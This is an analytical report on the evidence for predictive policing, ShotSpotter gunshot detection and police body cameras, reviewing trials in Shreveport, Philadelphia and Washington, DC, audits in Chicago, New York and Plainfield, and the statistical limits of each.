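The police in Shreveport tested whether patrols guided by predictions would cut property crime more than their usual method of sending extra patrols to recent clusters of crime. RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the trial in 2014. The department grouped six districts by crime level, then randomly chose three to receive monthly prediction maps. All six could pay officers overtime to target property crime, so the maps were meant to be the only difference between the two groups of districts.

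Over seven months in 2012, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district with the prediction maps and by 24 without them, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference of 16 crimes has a standard error of 53.6, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 121 fewer crimes to 89 more. Districts with the maps had averaged 357 crimes in those months of 2011, so the interval runs from roughly a 34% drop to a 25% rise. RAND calculated that the trial could reliably detect only a drop of about 30% or more.

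The patrols also varied widely. Commanders were supposed to meet monthly to agree on what officers should do in the marked cells, but the meetings never took place. Two of the three districts shared a commander, who picked officers for the work and had them question people with serious criminal records. In the third, officers concentrated on drugs and truancy and also answered ordinary calls. Overtime fell from about 1,140 hours in August to 410 in September because of holidays, injuries and a shortage of volunteers, and it never recovered.

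In the first four months, crime in the two districts with the more intensive patrols was about 35% lower than in their matched control districts, a statistically significant difference. Supporters of predictive policing can reasonably cite this as a sign of what it does when carried out properly, but RAND found the result only after dividing the data by month and commander, and noted that the two groups of districts had diverged by similar amounts several times in the previous five years. It is also unclear whether the maps caused the difference, since these districts had more patrol hours and a different style of policing.

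The officers mostly credited the patrols. RAND's observers saw them look at new maps and remark that they already knew where the hot spots were. The marked cells changed so little that the department's analysts began updating the forecast monthly instead of weekly, which supports the officers' view. Officers also said that residents had become friendlier and now waved at patrol cars. They were in a good position to notice this, but the extra time they spent talking to people could have caused it without any prediction.

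### Philadelphia: three kinds of patrol

Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, 2020) took HunchLab's predictions as given and tested what police should do with them. Philadelphia's police department randomly assigned 20 districts to four conditions, five to each. In the first, supervisors told officers at roll call which cells the software had highlighted. In the second, a marked police car also spent the shift in those cells, and in the third the car was unmarked. The control districts had no access to the software. The experiment had two three-month phases, one on property crime from June 2015 and one on violent crime from that November, with a new random assignment before the second. The researchers had no financial interest in HunchLab or its owner.

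Each day, the software marked three cells per district, each 500 feet square, for one eight-hour shift. The researchers made its task harder than usual by requiring three cells even in districts with little crime. They also had it sometimes skip the top-ranked cells at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same places was boring. Officers drove through the surrounding streets to reach a marked cell, so the researchers also counted crimes in the neighboring cells.

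With marked cars, property crime in these areas was 31% lower than in the control districts, with a 95% interval from 73% lower to 78% higher. The other two conditions did no better than the control. Crime was an estimated 11% higher where officers only heard about the cells at roll call and 13% higher with unmarked cars, both with similarly wide intervals. The roll-call result matters to buyers because the cheapest way to use the software is to tell officers about the cells and leave them to visit if they have time.

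Ratcliffe and colleagues call the 31% reduction a substantial benefit but say it was not statistically significant. They warn against judging the results by significance alone and argue that the usual reasoning about samples does not apply, because they studied the city's districts themselves rather than a sample of them. The main uncertainty remains, however, because no one knows what would have happened in the five marked-car districts without the cars, and a different random assignment would have put the cars in other districts.

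The results for violent crime show the danger of relying on such estimates. In districts where officers were only told about the cells, violent crime was 56% higher than in the control districts, and in districts with marked cars it was 24% higher. Ratcliffe and colleagues found no theoretical explanation for the 56% rise and advise great caution about it. Their advice applies equally to the 31% fall in property crime, for which the statistical evidence is slightly weaker.

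Even if the marked cars did work, they prevented few crimes. The five control districts recorded 68 property crimes in the predicted areas over the whole phase, so a 31% fall means about 21 fewer crimes. Five cars on eight-hour shifts for 90 days provide 3,600 hours of patrol, or about 170 hours per crime prevented. This excludes any benefit in the hours after the patrols, when the researchers found a further fall in property crime that was also not statistically significant.

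The table shows the main results of the three trials. The intervals for Los Angeles and Shreveport are calculated from the published counts and standard errors.

| Trial | What chance decided | Compared with | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, software against analysts | Which map officers received each day | Analysts' maps | Property crime in the whole division | About 1% lower | 7% lower to 5% higher |
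| Los Angeles, regression | Not the minutes of patrol | No patrol of the cells | Property crime in the whole division | 7.4% lower | 1% to 14% lower |
| Shreveport | Which of six districts got prediction maps | Patrols of ordinary hot spots | Property crimes per district in seven months | 16 fewer | 121 fewer to 89 more |
| Philadelphia, marked cars | Which of 20 districts got the cars | Normal patrol, no software | Property crime in and around the cells | 31% lower | 73% lower to 78% higher |

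A department deciding whether to replace its analysts or its usual hot-spot maps with software needs a comparison like the ones in Los Angeles and Shreveport. Philadelphia's control districts, by contrast, had neither the software nor the dedicated car, so a fall in crime could have come from the car alone. Parking it in three blocks that an experienced sergeant had chosen might have worked just as well.

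### Why a 60% fall was too small to detect

The Philadelphia researchers later studied why their trial could not settle the question. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe looked only at the marked cells, without their neighbors. At least one property crime occurred in those cells on 3.3% of shifts in the control districts and 1.3% in the marked-car districts. The marked-car rate was 60% lower, but the difference was between 15 shifts and 6, out of 450 in each group.

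The shifts are not independent tests, because they come from only ten districts, five in each group, and districts differ from one another in ways that last all summer. Even if the shifts were independent, a difference of 15 to 6 would be only borderline statistically significant. A single quiet district in one group could account for much of the gap. With so few crimes and districts, the trial had only about a 14% chance of detecting a real 60% fall.

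The title refers to Pope Francis's visit to Philadelphia in September 2015, which was one of the reasons the researchers had scheduled a break between the two phases. Taylor and Ratcliffe estimated that the power would still have been about 14% if the property-crime phase had run for 180 days instead of 90. Doubling the days adds shifts but no new districts, and the differences between districts are the larger source of uncertainty, so the pope's visit does not explain the low power.

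The researchers also calculated the statistical power of other designs. Giving marked cars to all 15 treatment districts would have raised the power to 24%, and running the trial in a much larger city, with 23 districts in each group, would have raised it to 32%. The only single change that passed the usual target of 80% was making the predicted areas 15 times larger, which raised the power to 85%. Combining the larger city with areas five times the original size would have raised it to 87%.

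The calculation holds only if patrols would cut crime by the same percentage in the larger areas. That is doubtful, since three cells, each 15 times larger, would cover about four tenths of a square mile, and one car cannot be as visible there as on three blocks. Larger areas would also bring more residents under police attention, as Taylor and Ratcliffe point out. A city could keep patrols equally dense by adding cars, but few departments could afford this for long.

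The same paper presents a graph as evidence that marked cars reduced crime across whole districts. During the summer, property crime dipped below its long-term trend in the marked-car districts but not in the other groups. The researchers call this exploratory, and it deserves little weight. The dip began before the patrols did, perhaps because of how the researchers smoothed the data, and in their main report on the trial they had judged that the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district.

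Small map cells were part of the software's appeal because a patrol can cover them. But narrower predictions leave fewer crimes to prevent, which makes it harder to tell whether patrols prevented any.

### What Philadelphia's officers thought

Researchers rode along on 101 shifts with the officers who patrolled the marked cells. Ratcliffe, Taylor and Fisher, in *Conflicts and congruencies between predictive policing and the patrol officer's craft*, used notes from these shifts to study how officers judged the predictions against their own experience. Most objections were that the software missed things officers knew. Two officers said a homicide had happened one block outside a marked cell and the cells had not moved afterwards, although one shooting often leads to another nearby. Some thought the whole idea was hopeless. One said that "no computer algorithm can interpret real life". Another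 told a researcher that street officers should choose the cells because they "know where crime is".

Officers also objected that the patrols kept them from other work. They wanted to back up colleagues and take their share of emergency calls, and early on many believed the experiment forbade them to leave the cells even to help another officer. The department had supplied no extra cars, so each car patrolling a marked cell left one fewer to answer calls. The officers knew their workload at first hand, and the trial's main outcome did not measure whether responses slowed elsewhere.

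The officers' judgment of the software's accuracy is less reliable. A property crime occurred in the marked cells on about one shift in thirty, so an officer could patrol them for weeks without seeing a correct prediction, even if the software had picked the best cells in the district. The officer would then give far too much weight to a memorable crime one block outside them. Nobody in Philadelphia tested whether the officers could choose better cells themselves. In Los Angeles and Kent, professional analysts chose cells less accurately than the aftershock model did, but those tests didn't involve patrol officers or HunchLab, the program used in Philadelphia.

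Some officers liked the experiment. One, who had worked in her district for years, said the cells took her down streets she had never patrolled. Others said they had more time to talk to residents and gather information. Like the residents' waves in Shreveport, these benefits came from slowing down and spending time in one place, and a department could get them without buying software.

Ratcliffe and colleagues noticed that officers readily accepted the department's ordinary crime maps, which used the same records as the software. They suggest that officers could interpret a map of past crimes, whereas with the software they were given a place to go. This may explain some of the officers' hostility to the software. If so, their complaints about its accuracy were partly complaints about who decides where they go.

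### Plainfield: fewer than one in 200

In 2023, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, checked predictions that software from PredPol (by then renamed Geolitica) had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, against the city's crime reports. According to its article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions from 2018 matched a reported crime in type, place and shift, a success rate of under 0.5%.

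Crimes prevented by patrols don't explain the low success rate in Plainfield, though the company's marketing invites that explanation. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that, according to Plainfield's records, officers entered the marked cells for only 129 of the 23,760 original predictions. The journalists removed those 129 from their analysis, and putting them back made no significant difference. Even if every one of those visits had prevented a crime, the success rate would still have been below 1%. Police officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols and that the visits were coincidences, so Plainfield had in effect repeated Kent's test unintentionally.

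The 0.5% success rate is less bad than it sounds, because the software made 80 predictions a day in a city of about 54,000 people that had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types over the ten months. With that many predictions, a perfect system that marked each crime exactly once would have had a success rate of 1.4%. The Markup's own figures suggest that the software did much better than chance on robberies and aggravated assaults, although The Markup concluded that it did only slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The software's cells matched a robbery or assault 32 times in 5,722 predictions. Cells placed at random across Plainfield's roughly six square miles would have done so about three times.

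Beating random cells is a low standard, since police already know which streets have the most crime. The audit did not compare the software with a simple map of past crimes, so it cannot show whether the software added anything to what officers knew. It does show that the predictions were of little practical use. The 32 matches involved only 20 separate incidents, so officers would have had to cover nearly 290 predictions for each robbery or assault they might have prevented. The software matched 8 of 116 burglaries. Overall, it anticipated 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%.

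The audit also relied on police records, which omit the many crimes that victims never report, so some predictions that looked wrong may have been right. Even if counting unreported crimes had doubled the number of correct predictions, the success rate would still have been under 1%.

Geolitica's website carries a much more favorable testimonial from Plainfield, in which a sergeant described a restaurant robbery ten feet from a predicted location and wrote, "I love our successes." Captain David Guarino told The Markup that he did not know of the incident and doubted that the department had used the software much, if at all. The robbery may well have happened as the sergeant described, since the audit found matches too. With 80 predictions a day, a department will occasionally have a striking success, but readers of the website cannot see the thousands of predictions that failed.

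Plainfield paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Guarino suggested that the money could have gone to a summer mentoring program for young people. Elgin, Illinois, also gave up the software. Its police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own experience led them to similar predictions. When the department raised concerns, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime. That limitation affects a large share of American police departments.

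### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police department applied prediction to individuals. In 2013, it drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in a shooting. They were rated this way largely because police had arrested them alongside people who were later killed. Commanders were supposed to use the list to offer help and warnings before anyone was shot.

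Three of the RAND researchers who evaluated Shreveport's program also studied Chicago's pilot of a list of people predicted to be at high risk of gun violence, in *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). The police department had not chosen the people on the list at random, so the researchers used a quasi-experimental design. They matched people on the list with others who had similar arrest records and backgrounds, and compared what happened to each group. People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the comparison group, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

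One explanation is that people on the list were more dangerous than their matches in ways the researchers could not measure. Matching cannot rule this out, but a lottery among people with equally high scores would have. Another explanation is that detectives used the list to look for suspects after a shooting, which would raise arrests without making anyone safer. This is plausible because the department had given officers little guidance on what to do with the names, and it would mean that a list meant to protect people was used to arrest them.

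Rare outcomes were a problem in Chicago too. In the year after the list came into use, the city had 405 homicides, and three of the victims were among the 426 people on the list. That is dozens of times the city's average rate, so the model did identify people in unusual danger. But if the police had saved all three, homicides would have fallen by less than 1%, and a trial with 426 people could not have detected a fall from three deaths to two, or even to none.

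The Chicago police later expanded the program to give risk scores to several hundred thousand people. The city's inspector general reported in January 2020 that the police had shut it down in November 2019.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

Many early customers have stopped using PredPol. Los Angeles dropped it in 2020, and Santa Cruz, which *Time* had praised for using it, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells the ShotSpotter gunshot-detection system, hired Geolitica's engineers and began moving its customers to a patrol platform called Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. It had bought HunchLab, the program used in the Philadelphia trial, in 2018.

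Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A list like Chicago's could fall under that ban, but maps that rank places remain legal. In August 2025, the British government announced an initial £4 million for an AI map of where crime is likely to happen in England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030.

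The three trials tested software from 2016 or earlier. Current models can use far more data and may well predict more of the crime. But crime on a single block during a single shift will still be rare, so a trial of a new map will need many more districts than Philadelphia had, or larger prediction areas. Kent's design is cheaper, and any department can copy it, at least to measure accuracy. Before using new software to direct patrols, a department can run it for a few months and compare its predictions with analysts' choices and a plain map of last year's crimes.

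## Gunshot detection and the audit of its alerts

A gunshot alert usually sends a patrol car to the scene, and the officers record what they find, so auditors can check alerts against those records one by one. Official auditors in Chicago and New York have done this for ShotSpotter, the market leader, which more than 200 agencies have adopted. Police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in the periods audited. SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, advertises an accuracy of about 97%.

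### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter uses about 20 microphones per square mile. When several of them pick up a loud, sudden sound, software locates the source by comparing when the sound reached each one, a method called multilateration. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 meters closer to the first. The points that fit this description form a curve on the map. A third microphone adds another curve, and the sound came from where the curves cross. The system also uses the angle at which the sound reached each microphone.

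The software discards sounds that clearly aren't gunfire, and company employees listen to the rest. They check the shape of the sound wave and how many microphones picked it up, then alert the police or dismiss the sound. The company aims to finish within 60 seconds. Fireworks are the hardest sounds to rule out, because they make a similar bang that carries a similar distance. ShotSpotter blamed noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem for the shots it missed in Manhattan.

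### The victim nobody phoned about

New York's police department argues that ShotSpotter gets officers to shootings faster, gives a more precise location than a caller would, and makes officers safer. Its responses appear in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, released in June 2024.

The most persuasive argument for gunshot detection is that it can lead police to people who are shot when nobody calls 911. According to *Firearm Acoustic Detection in Hartford, Connecticut*, witnesses fail to report more than 80% of illegal gunfire. A police chief whose officers have followed an alert to a bleeding victim will readily accept a few trips that find nothing.

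Such a story is easier to check than most testimonials, because the police have the time of the alert and the time of the first 911 call, if anyone made one. These records can show that the alert came first, but not that the victim would have died without it, since a neighbor might have called two minutes later. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police drove the victim to the hospital in 36% of the shootings reported by gunshot alerts and in 4% of those reported through 911. Death rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

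In the New York audit, 33 of the 122 alerts (27%) that police confirmed as shootings in June 2023 had no matching 911 call. The audit does not give the number of those 33 in which someone was hit, and some may have involved only shell casings. The true share of detected shootings for which the alert was the only report is probably above 27%, because a 911 call was one of the things that could confirm an alert, so unreported shots were harder to confirm.

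### Where the 97% comes from

ShotSpotter commissioned Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) to check its advertised accuracy rate. ShotSpotter sent customers 672,496 alerts from 2019 to 2021, and Edgeworth calculated an accuracy of 97.69%, with false alarms making up 0.36% of alerts.

This calculation counts an alert as an error only if the customer, a police department, reports a suspected mistake and the company agrees after reviewing the incident. All other alerts count as correct. ShotSpotter has described the rate as "derived directly from police department reporting". But an officer who searches a street and finds nothing cannot prove that there was no shot, and has little reason to file a complaint.

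Edgeworth knew that some customers report far fewer errors than others. When it excluded the 10% of customers who reported the fewest errors, the accuracy rate fell by less than one percentage point, so these customers were not inflating the average by much. The test cannot show what the rate would be if every department reported every false alarm, because it only compares customers with one another. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) conclude that the company's method falls short of a reasonable level of scientific rigor.

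Suppose a department receives 1,000 alerts and its officers get the same results as New York's did in June 2023. They find evidence of a shooting at 130 scenes, conclude that there was no shot at 50, perhaps because they find firecrackers, and can't tell whether there was a shot at the other 820. If the department complains as often as the average customer in Edgeworth's data, it reports about 4 false alarms and 19 other errors, such as missed shots or wrong locations.

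| How to score the 1,000 alerts | Counted as correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct only the errors the department reported | 977 | 97.7% |
| Deduct every alert that officers judged to be no shot | 950 | 95% |
| Leave out the alerts that officers could not settle | 130 of 180 | 72% |
| Count only alerts confirmed by evidence | 130 | 13% |

If the officers judged the settled cases correctly, real gunfire caused between 13% and 95% of the alerts, and the records cannot narrow that range. The middle estimate of 72% assumes that the 820 unsettled alerts resemble the 180 settled ones, but they may not, because burnt firecrackers may be easier or harder to find than shell casings.

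Even the 95% is hard to reconcile with the company's false-alarm rate. New York's officers judged 5% of alerts to be unfounded, about 14 times the 0.36% in Edgeworth's data. June may have unusually many false alarms because people set off fireworks before the Fourth of July. The other likely explanation is that departments report only a small fraction of the false alarms they find.

### A contract that ignored false alarms

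New York's contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered. The score was

alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shots missed + shots wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%, well below the 90% target. If it had sent 165 more alerts that month, all false, its score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90%. The audit does not suggest that the company did this, but the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* describes the contract as giving the company a significant incentive to over-report.

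The formula also understates the number of missed shots, because it counts only those that police learn about from a caller or a patrol.

### How to audit the alerts

An auditor should choose the alerts for an outcome audit without looking at how they turned out. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers all 50,176 alerts that the city dispatched officers to between January 2020 and May 2021. New York's auditors first picked July 2022, because ShotSpotter's contract score was lowest then, and September 2022, because it was the latest month available. They later added January to June 2023. Choosing a bad month on purpose would normally bias an audit, but July had the highest share of confirmed alerts of the eight months, 20%. September had 17%, and the monthly share in 2023 ranged from 8% to 13%.

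Next, the auditor must decide what counts as confirmation. Chicago's Inspector General used the code that officers report at the end of each call, and counted an alert as confirmed if the code probably involved a gun. The most common such codes were reckless firearm discharge (1,622 alerts) and aggravated battery with a handgun (1,131). The office counted every homicide as a shooting, which slightly favors ShotSpotter because about one in ten of Chicago's homicides in 2020 were not shootings. It left out 766 cases of damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have been bullet holes.

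New York accepted a wider range of evidence, including casings, a gun, video, an eyewitness, a victim or a 911 call. If a firework triggered an alert, a neighbor who also mistook it for a gunshot and called 911 could therefore have confirmed a false alarm. Because the two cities used different definitions, their percentages are not directly comparable.

The auditor also has to account for the 8,346 alerts for which Chicago had no final code. The 4,556 gun-related cases are 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a code. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth if many of the uncoded alerts are duplicates, and the data did contain about 8,400 events marked as duplicates. Even if every uncoded alert were a gun-related case, the share of all alerts would be only 25.7%. Including the 766 damage cases raises the 10.9% to 12.7%.

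Neither audit compared the alerts with a counterfactual. An obvious one is the share of ordinary 911 calls about gunfire that lead to evidence. Piza and colleagues cite an early study in St. Louis, where officers found ballistic evidence after about 2% of alerts and 17% of calls about shots across the city. But that system dates from before 2011, when the company began reviewing sounds itself, so the current version may do better.

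In a randomized trial in Philadelphia, which Piza and colleagues also describe, researchers assigned 17 surveillance-camera sites to receive a gunshot sensor from another vendor and 17 to go without. Over eight months, police responses to reported gunfire more than tripled around the sensors, but confirmed shootings did not increase significantly.

### No casing, no shot?

New York's police objected that officers often cannot confirm a real shooting. A revolver keeps its casings, and someone firing from a car may drive off with them. They added that evidence sometimes turns up days later. This is a good reason not to call the unconfirmed alerts false, but the New York City Comptroller replied that the police could track later confirmations and had chosen not to.

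A department could narrow the uncertainty at modest cost. Officers could return in daylight to a random sample of unconfirmed scenes. Independent acoustic experts could also listen to the recordings, mixed with recordings of known gunshots and fireworks, without being told the source of each. Test firing alone would not be enough, because it measures only how many real shots the system misses. In an early field trial in Redwood City, California, a system detected nearly 80% of blank rounds, but that figure does not show how often a firework would set it off.

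Even if these checks proved that every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, officers would still have left about seven out of eight scenes with no victim, witness or casing. New York's auditors estimated that police spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts they could not confirm or judged unfounded. If officers always went in pairs, that equals 71 twelve-hour shifts for one officer. The estimate is rough because the recorded closing time is not always when the officers left. The department said it did not pay overtime for this work, but the officers could have been answering other calls.

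Alerts can also harm people who live near the microphones. Chicago's Inspector General read a sample of 72 police stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match the number of any alert. In ten of them, officers gave the area's frequent alerts as one of their reasons for the stop or for what they did during it. In one case, a man swore at passing officers and had something heavy in his pocket. The officers cited the many alerts nearby, searched him for a weapon and found none. Frequent false alarms on a street could therefore give police more legal grounds to frisk its residents.

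### Minutes and seconds

The claim about speed is better supported, though the advantage is smaller than advertised. According to published figures, New York's police reached alerts about five minutes sooner than emergency calls, but those calls included burglaries and robberies. When the auditors counted only 911 calls about outdoor gunfire, they found that officers took 3 minutes 50 seconds to reach alerts and 5 minutes 28 seconds to reach calls.

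The police responded that witnesses may hesitate for minutes before calling 911, and that timing starts only with the call. They are right, but timing for ShotSpotter alerts also starts late, on average 43 seconds after the shot. Measured from the shot, ShotSpotter's lead is 55 seconds plus however long the caller waits.

Piza and colleagues used GPS data from patrol cars in Chicago and Kansas City, Missouri, to measure how long officers took to park at the scene after coming within 500 meters of a reported shot. In Kansas City, officers took 124 seconds less for alerts than for 911 calls about gunfire (95% interval 83 to 166, calculated from the standard errors). In Chicago, they took 10 seconds less (4 to 16). According to a University of Michigan (2026) summary, ShotSpotter had no meaningful effect on response times in Detroit.

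### More casings, the same number of shootings

Kansas City installed ShotSpotter over 3.5 square miles in 2012. To estimate what would have happened without it, Piza and colleagues built a comparison area from streets elsewhere in the city. They weighted the streets so that their combined numbers of shootings, arrests and 911 calls about gunfire before 2012 matched those of the covered area. They did the same for the pilot that Chicago began in 2012. The table shows the difference between the covered and comparison areas afterwards, with 95% intervals.

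| Outcome | Kansas City, 2012–2019 | Chicago pilot, 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic evidence collected | +30% (+7% to +59%) | No data |
| Guns recovered | +11% (−0.3% to +24%) | −6% (−26% to +13%) |
| 911 calls about gunfire | −22% (−29% to −14%) | +45% (+28% to +57%) |
| Fatal shootings | −1% (−26% to +31%) | +31% (−20% to +90%) |
| Non-fatal shootings | −1% (−24% to +15%) | +5% (−14% to +22%) |
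| Gun assaults and robberies | −1% (−10% to +8%) | +28% (+8% to +45%) |

In Kansas City, police collected 476 pieces of ballistic evidence in the covered area, compared with an expected 365. Evidence collection also rose by 30% in the ring of streets just outside it. Piza and colleagues see this as the benefit spreading, but officers in that part of the city may also have become more diligent about picking up casings, which could explain some of the increase inside the covered area.

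More evidence did not lead to fewer shootings. A casing can link two crimes to the same gun, but that link prevents another crime only if detectives find the person who fired the gun and take that person off the street. In Kansas City, police were no better at solving shootings in the covered area. The gap between recovering evidence and solving cases is clearer in Chicago, where the numbers are larger. The odds that police recovered a gun after a fatal shooting were 45% higher in covered areas (interval 9% to 91%), but the odds that they solved the case were 2% lower (22% lower to 24% higher).

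If shootings in Kansas City had not changed, 911 calls may have fallen because residents expected the microphones to alert police for them. The University of Michigan summary interprets a similar drop this way and adds that calls later rose again. A department could easily advertise the Kansas City drop as a fall in gunfire. Fewer calls would also give police fewer descriptions of the gunman, which microphones cannot provide.

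By 2018 Chicago had extended ShotSpotter to about 100 square miles in ten stages. When Piza and colleagues pooled the stages, the covered areas had significantly more shootings than their comparison areas. The microphones probably didn't cause this. Gun assaults and robberies also rose significantly in eight of the ten stages, and many of those crimes involve no shots, so the covered areas were probably getting worse for other reasons. In *Staggered Deployment of Gunshot Detection Technology in Chicago, IL*, a 2024 journal article, Connealy, Piza and other members of the same team found no effect on shootings, gun crimes or calls about gunfire.

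A study of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 also found no significant effect on gun homicides or on arrests for murder and weapons offenses. The study could easily have missed a local benefit, because the microphones cover only a small part of a county. If they covered the streets where a fifth of a county's gun homicides happen and prevented a fifth of those, the county's total would fall by 4%.

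Some results are favorable. An evaluation in Cincinnati found 46% fewer gun assaults in the covered area than in its comparison area. New York University's Policing Project reported a significant drop in gun violence in St. Louis, but according to *Surveillance Technologies and Constitutional Law*, the project receives funding from ShotSpotter, and most other studies have found the opposite. SoundThinking's *Response to Campaign Zero Claims* (2024) calls a reduction in gun violence the "wrong expectation".

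If so, the case for ShotSpotter depends heavily on the victims whom officers reach in time, and these studies cannot rule out that there are some. The interval for fatal shootings in Kansas City runs from about 28 fewer deaths over seven years to 34 more, so an effect of one life saved a year is well within it. A department could get better evidence by counting the wounded people its officers found before anyone called 911 and asking trauma surgeons which of them would have died if help had come a few minutes later.

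### The contracts after the audits

Chicago ended its contract in September 2024, as Brandon Johnson had promised when he ran for mayor, although most of the city council wanted to keep the system. Because the microphones covered only some police districts, researchers can now study the shutdown with a difference-in-differences comparison between those districts and the rest of the city.

New York's auditors advised the police not to renew the contract without a more thorough evaluation. The department disagreed, saying there was no time for one and that losing the service might endanger the public. It later signed an extension at $85,097 per square mile a year, which would come to about $7.7 million a year for the 90 square miles covered at the time of the audit. The Comptroller, Brad Lander, refused to register the extension. He cited the audit's findings, but his formal objection was that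 the extension broke the city's procurement rules.

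## Body cameras in Washington, DC, and AI review of their footage

Tools such as Draft One now reuse the audio from police body cameras, but American departments bought the cameras largely hoping to change behavior. Supporters expected officers and the public to calm down once they knew a camera was running, an idea known as the civilizing effect.

### Rialto: one set of officers, two kinds of shift

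The first randomized test of police body cameras took place in Rialto, a California city of 100,000 people. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland (2014), in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, studied all 54 of the city's frontline officers for a year from February 2012. Each week, they randomly chose the patrol shifts on which officers would wear cameras. Officers logged 8 uses of force in the 489 shifts with cameras and 17 in the 499 without. The department received 3 complaints that year, down from 24 the year before. Farrar was Rialto's police chief, and Taser, the company now called Axon, supplied the cameras.

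According to Marginal Revolution's *The Effect of Police Body Cameras* (2015), the trial showed that cameras "sharply reduce" both force and complaints. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* credits early successes like this with starting a wave of adoption. After a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown in 2014, the Obama administration announced $75 million to help equip up to 50,000 officers with cameras.

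Rialto's results were a weak basis for that much spending. If cameras made no difference, a split in force incidents at least as uneven as 17 to 8 would still happen about 11% of the time. The published 95% interval runs from 79% less force with cameras to 10% more. The trial did not show that cameras reduced complaints, since two of the three came from shifts with cameras and one from a shift without. The fall from 24 to 3 compares the trial year with the year before it, when complaints had already dropped from 51 to 24 without cameras.

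Another problem with the design was that the same officers worked shifts with and without cameras. This can cause **contamination**, where the control group picks up some of the treatment's effect. An officer who explains himself politely for the camera on Monday may do the same without it on Tuesday. Suppose officers normally use force in 10 of every 100 shifts, and cameras cut that to 5. If half of the improvement carries over to shifts without cameras, officers use force in 7.5 of every 100 of those shifts, and the trial shows a reduction of a third instead of a half.

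Ariel and colleagues knew about this risk but did not randomize individual officers, because Rialto's officers patrolled in changing teams and because two groups of 27 could have revealed only a very large effect. They believe that contamination did occur, because officers learned restraint on camera and kept it up off camera. Officers used force about 1.5 times per 1,000 public contacts in the year before the trial, compared with 0.78 times in the control shifts and 0.33 times in the camera shifts during the trial.

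The same numbers would appear if something else had reduced force across the department that year. A chief who runs an experiment on the use of force may well make his officers more careful, or less inclined to record minor incidents. Every Rialto officer wore a camera at some point, so nobody can separate the cameras' effect from these other explanations.

*Contagious Accountability* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), a larger study with the same difficulty, pooled seven trials that randomized shifts. Complaints fell by 93% from before the trials to during them, but did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras. The researchers interpreted this as good conduct spreading from shifts with cameras to those without. The figures are also consistent with complaints having fallen for other reasons.

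### How Washington ran its trial

Washington's police department had more than 3,800 officers, and the law required all of them to wear cameras by the end of 2016. Because the cameras arrived in batches and the department installed them one district at a time, many officers would have had to wait even without a trial. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock chose at random which officers would wait in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*.

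The trial covered 2,224 officers in seven police districts and three special units. In most districts, the researchers paired officers with similar characteristics, such as race, sex, length of service, past use of force and patrol area, then gave a camera to one of each pair at random. Pairing keeps most of the cameras from going by chance to the officers who use the most force. At first, 1,189 officers got cameras and 1,035 did not. The control officers began receiving theirs in mid-December 2016 (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*).

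Two districts started first, in June 2015, and served as a pilot. The researchers used the pilot data to calculate that a trial randomizing individual officers would need to run for at least six months to detect an effect. Officers in every district were in the trial for at least seven months.

Yokum and Ravishankar worked for the city government, which had already committed to the cameras, so they had reason to limit their own freedom in analyzing the results. In October 2016, before obtaining the outcome data, the team published a plan listing every analysis it would run. Two groups of statisticians then did the calculations independently.

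The outcomes came from records the city already kept, such as the reports officers must file when they use force, complaints, arrests, tickets and officers' injuries. Yokum and colleagues counted incidents per officer, not per encounter, because cameras might also change how many people an officer stops. They analyzed all officers by intention to treat. According to the *Errata on Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)*, officers with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year and control officers uploaded 14, so few officers crossed from one group to the other.

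### What the Washington trial rules out

The table covers the 1,922 officers in the seven patrol districts. The estimates come from the *Supplementary Materials* to Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), and the intervals are calculated from their standard errors. All rates are per 1,000 officers per year.

| Outcome | Rate without cameras | Change with cameras | 95% interval | Interval as a share of the rate without cameras |
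|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious uses of force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | −38% to +114% |
| Uses of force at night | 475 | −33 | −161 to +95 | −34% to +20% |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | −9% to +49% |
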